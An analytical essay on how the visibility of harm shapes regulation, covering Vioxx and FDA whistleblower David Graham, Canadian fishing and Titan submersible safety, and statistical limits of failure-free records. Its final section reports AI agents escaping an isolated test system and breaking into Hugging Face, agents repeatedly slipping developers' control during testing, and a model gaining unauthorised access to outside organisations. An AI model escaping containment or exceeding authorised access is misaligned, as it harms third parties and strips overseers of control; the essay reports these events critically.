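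Finding the extra cases requires comparing large groups. David Graham, who worked in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, spent nearly three years on such a study with Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health care provider. He told a Senate committee in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004* that the risk of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death was 3.7 times as high on high-dose Vioxx as on its main competitor, and 1.5 times as high on the low dose.

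These figures also show why it is hard to sue over common illnesses. If a drug multiplies the risk of a heart attack by R, then (R − 1)/R of the heart attacks among its users are extra, which is 73 per cent for the high dose but only 33 per cent for the low dose. A court that asks whether the drug "more likely than not" caused a particular heart attack could, on this evidence alone, find for every high-dose patient and against every low-dose patient, even though the drug would have caused a third of the low-dose patients' heart attacks.

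An FDA memo based on Graham's study put the total at 27,785 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths between 1999 and 2003, as reported in KFF Health News' *FDA Researcher Says Supervisors Delayed Vioxx Study That Found Cardiovascular Risks*. Graham considered that conservative. Using the higher risks found in two of Merck's trials, he estimated 88,000 to 139,000 cases and thought 30 to 40 per cent of these people had probably died. Merck's chief executive replied that nobody could estimate the number from the available data, according to the Pink Sheet's *Merck, FDA Dispute Safety Reviewer's Estimate Of Vioxx-Related Events*.

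Graham asked the senators to imagine two to four airliners crashing every week for five years. He admitted that the comparison ignored that many people survive heart attacks. The deaths he estimated would still equal roughly one crash a week, whereas the FAA grounded the 737 MAX after two crashes.

In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits against it, and Congress gave the FDA more power over drugs already on sale. Statistics can eventually reveal harm that leaves no wreckage, but somebody has to pay for the study, wait for the results and persuade others to believe them.

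### How the FDA treated Graham

Merck published a trial in November 2000 in which patients on high-dose Vioxx had five times as many heart attacks as those on another painkiller, naproxen. The company said this was because naproxen protected the heart. About 18 months later the FDA added information about the risk to the drug's label, but according to Graham, doctors prescribed the high dose as often as before.

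In August 2004 Graham concluded that nobody should use the high dose of Vioxx. He testified that his managers pressed him to change this conclusion and threatened to stop him from presenting the study at a conference. The head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs suggested a change because the agency was "not contemplating" a warning against the high dose. At a meeting on 22 September, a senior manager called the study "a scientific rumor". Eight days later Merck withdrew Vioxx, after another of its own trials found a higher risk.

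California Healthline's *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job* reports that Graham feared for his job and consulted a group that helps whistleblowers. HealthDay's *FDA, Drug Industry Under Fire on Safety* (2004) reports that FDA officials rejected the charge that they had acted too slowly. But David Campen, a co-author of the study, also described internal emails as an effort to delay its publication, and Merck's withdrawal of Vioxx makes it hard to argue that the safety concerns did not merit discussion.

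Graham's office had no power to restrict a drug, so it had to persuade the division that had approved it, whose staff would then have to admit a mistake. Approval also shifted the burden of proof. A company first had to show convincingly that its drug worked, but once the drug was approved, Graham said, the FDA treated it as safe until someone showed "with 95% or greater certainty" that it wasn't. He compared this to leaving your umbrella at home when there is an 80 per cent chance of rain. He was right that the rule favours a drug whenever data are scarce, though the comparison is slightly inaccurate, because a standard significance test does not give the probability that a drug is harmful.

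By 2004 Graham had recommended the withdrawal of 12 drugs, and only two were still on sale. Many of the drugs he helped remove caused unusual injuries such as sudden liver failure, a rare anaemia or damaged heart valves. When a fairly healthy person's liver fails, a doctor will ask what they have been taking. The contrast with Vioxx fits the idea that traceable harm makes an objector easier to believe. However, the list comes from Graham himself, and the FDA was slow to act on some of those drugs too.

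### Fishing boats and a famous submersible

The deaths of five people on the Titan led to two official investigations. From 2010 to 2025, 143 people died in 97 accidents in Canadian commercial fishing, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Commercial fishing safety*. The Board considers most such deaths preventable. It has made 55 recommendations about fishing vessels and has kept the subject on its list of key safety problems since 2010. When the Board wrote its latest account, the government had not yet published its proposed rules for designing and building fishing vessels.

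Fishing deaths are visible in all three ways. A boat can capsize in minutes, the whole village knows who was on board, and investigators can often say what went wrong, such as an owner altering the boat without checking its stability or a crew not wearing flotation devices. But the accidents kill one or two people at a time, in different places, and no single faulty part explains them. The owner may be among the dead, which leaves nobody to sue. Visible harm can therefore continue for decades if each accident is small and people are used to it.

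About three-quarters of Canada's registered commercial vessels need no certificate, and the government does not routinely inspect them. Vessels that do need a certificate can still go to sea without one. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada notes in its Titan report that the fishing vessel Arctic Fox II did so because its owner never asked for an inspection.

Passenger submersibles got a new safety bulletin less than three years after the Titan's loss, although the Board could find only six submersibles of any kind on the Canadian register. This may be fair, because the Titan's final hull failed on its fourteenth dive to the Titanic, and no ordinary fishing boat is that dangerous. But better rules for fishing boats would probably save more lives.

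The attention an accident gets also depends on more than the number of deaths. In March 2025 the tourist submersible Sindbad sank in the Red Sea with 50 people aboard. Six died, one more than on the Titan, but the sinking drew far less attention. The Canadian investigators made good use of the attention to the Titan by also asking for better oversight of ordinary uncertified vessels. Fishing may have become safer, since IIMS's *Commercial fishing remains key safety issue says TSB annual report* attributes three deaths to it in 2025, but one year is too short to tell.

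### What a run of successes can prove

A record of n uses without a failure limits how dangerous a system is likely to be, but doesn't show that it is safe. If the chance of failure on each use is p, the chance of no failures in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this falls to 5 per cent. If the risk were any higher, a record this clean would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring.

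Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound on p is about 3/n.

| Record | n | 3/n | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle flights before Challenger's last | 24 | 12.5% | 11.7% |
| Final Titan hull's earlier dives to 3,840 metres | 13 | 23% | 21% |

NASA's 24 successful flights therefore could not rule out a 12 per cent chance of disaster on each launch. That figure is an upper bound, not an estimate of the risk. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1.5 per cent. Counting joints instead of flights gives about the same bound. Each flight had six of the booster joints in question, so 24 flights gave 144 successes and a bound of about 2 per cent for one joint. For the six joints on the next flight, the combined bound is again about 12 per cent.

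The calculation assumes that all uses are alike and that one doesn't affect the next. Challenger's last launch was much colder than any before it, so n was zero for launches in that sort of cold, and the earlier flights could not put any limit on the risk.

The Titan violates the assumption more seriously, because each deep dive could weaken the hull. The submersible had also hit the bow of the Titanic in July 2022. Thirteen successful dives might therefore have been a reason to worry more about the fourteenth, and the true risk could have been well above 21 per cent.

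A safety record also depends on somebody noticing the failures. AECL could describe the Therac-25's record as clean only because it did not accept that the burns were overdoses. Likewise, every heart attack caused by Vioxx that a doctor attributed to age made the drug look safer than it was.

A long record without failures is still useful, but showing that a risk is low takes many uses. To show that a risk is below one in 1,000 per use, an operator needs 3,000 uses without a failure. To show the yearly risk of one in ten million in the safety case example, an AI system would need 30 million years without a failure. AI companies also replace their models every few months, so part of the count starts again each time.

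### What regulators and companies overlook

A regulator that approves a harmful product may have to explain itself to Congress. If it delays a good one, some people may die whom the product would have saved, but their families rarely know that. So officials have a reason to be too cautious.

The history of American drug law offers some support. Congress passed the 1938 law after a medicine made with antifreeze killed about 100 children. It tightened the law in 1962 after thalidomide caused birth defects in an estimated 5,000 to 10,000 children overseas. Both changes made approval harder to get. In 1988, by contrast, AIDS activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to drugs, and the agency later sped up some approvals. The harm from delay was visible in this case because people with AIDS knew they were waiting for a treatment.

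Graham thought the FDA had the opposite fault, and told the senators that it treated drug companies as clients and overvalued the drugs it approved. The diabetes drug Rezulin, which could destroy the liver, came off the market in Britain in December 1997 but stayed on sale in the United States until March 2000. Graham said its maker was earning about $2 million a day from it, which comes to more than $1.5 billion over that period.

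Each view may be right about a different stage. An official who fears blame for a bad approval will be slow to approve, but once the drug is on sale, the same fear makes it hard to admit that the approval was wrong.

Companies have their own bias because they can see what a delay costs, while an accident that never happens doesn't appear in their accounts. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada makes this point about OceanGate, whose managers could measure how much money they saved but not how much safety they gave up. To save money, OceanGate reused the titanium rings and domes from the first Titan in the second. The second Titan then dived successfully, which made the saving look sensible.

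A serious accident can ruin a company, which gives its owners a strong reason to prevent one, but this incentive works best when the harm would be quick and traceable. OceanGate stopped operating after the implosion, and the grounding of the 737 MAX cost Boeing billions of dollars. A company selling a drug like Vioxx, however, could expect years of sales before anyone proved that the drug caused harm. The incentive is also weaker for a company that is running out of money, because a long delay could ruin it as surely as an accident.

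### Did the Hugging Face break-in change anything?

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated test system and broken into Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to California's complaint, described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI did not notice until well after others had contained the attack and alerted the FBI, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), which cites Reuters.

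The harm was unusually visible for an AI incident, though nobody was hurt. It came to light within days, the victim was a well-known company whose chief executive went on national television, and OpenAI confirmed that its own models were responsible.

Less visible incidents had drawn much less attention. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had recently documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving at all the major AI companies. California also alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

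OpenAI's release decisions seem more cautious after the break-in. In February it had released GPT-5.3-Codex with disputed safeguards, but in August it slowed work on GPT-6 Astra, and in September it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company also promised to isolate its test systems better and spend more on stopping misbehaving models. A source told Axios that the break-in had started a broader change in how AI companies thought about building larger models safely.

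There are other explanations. GPT-6 Astra's test results suggested that it might be extremely good at hacking, and under OpenAI's framework, such results called for a response even without a break-in. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares, and safety researchers were leaving. Britain's AI Security Institute had also reported 19 unsanctioned actions by models during tests, most of them by an Anthropic model.

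The better test systems are the easiest change to attribute to the break-in because they address what went wrong. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra may also be connected, since the model's main fault was failing to stay within what users had authorised. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company would have released a model with the same results in June.

Anthropic provides a rough comparison. Its models were also improving fast, and it was also about to sell shares. In July it disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests, as CBS News reported. That incident got far less publicity, and in August Anthropic argued that it had no need to pause. This is what one would expect if publicity made the difference, but it could also be that Anthropic's incidents were less serious or that it had better safeguards.

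State officials began suing OpenAI before the break-in, so some of the later legal action would probably have happened without it. Florida sued first, on 1 June, over harm to ChatGPT's users, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that at least eight states had sued over the chatbot by mid-November.

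After the break-in, states began asking how OpenAI tests models before release. On 3 August, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers about the attack, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Alabama followed with a subpoena three weeks later, announced in the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

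California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of misleading the public about safety, in violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and of creating a public nuisance. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The figure comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though not all of these incidents were cyberattacks.

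OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. That may well be true, and visibility would help explain it, because a prosecutor can build a case much more easily around a famous attack than around dozens of little-known incidents.

The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The state also seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, each defendant would owe only $200,000, so the court order matters far more.

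The nuisance claim could also make liability depend less on visible harm. An ordinary lawsuit requires an injured victim, but California argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the value of unsafe testing. If the court accepts this argument, a state could act against a dangerous test before it hurts anyone. By mid-November, no court had ruled on either claim.
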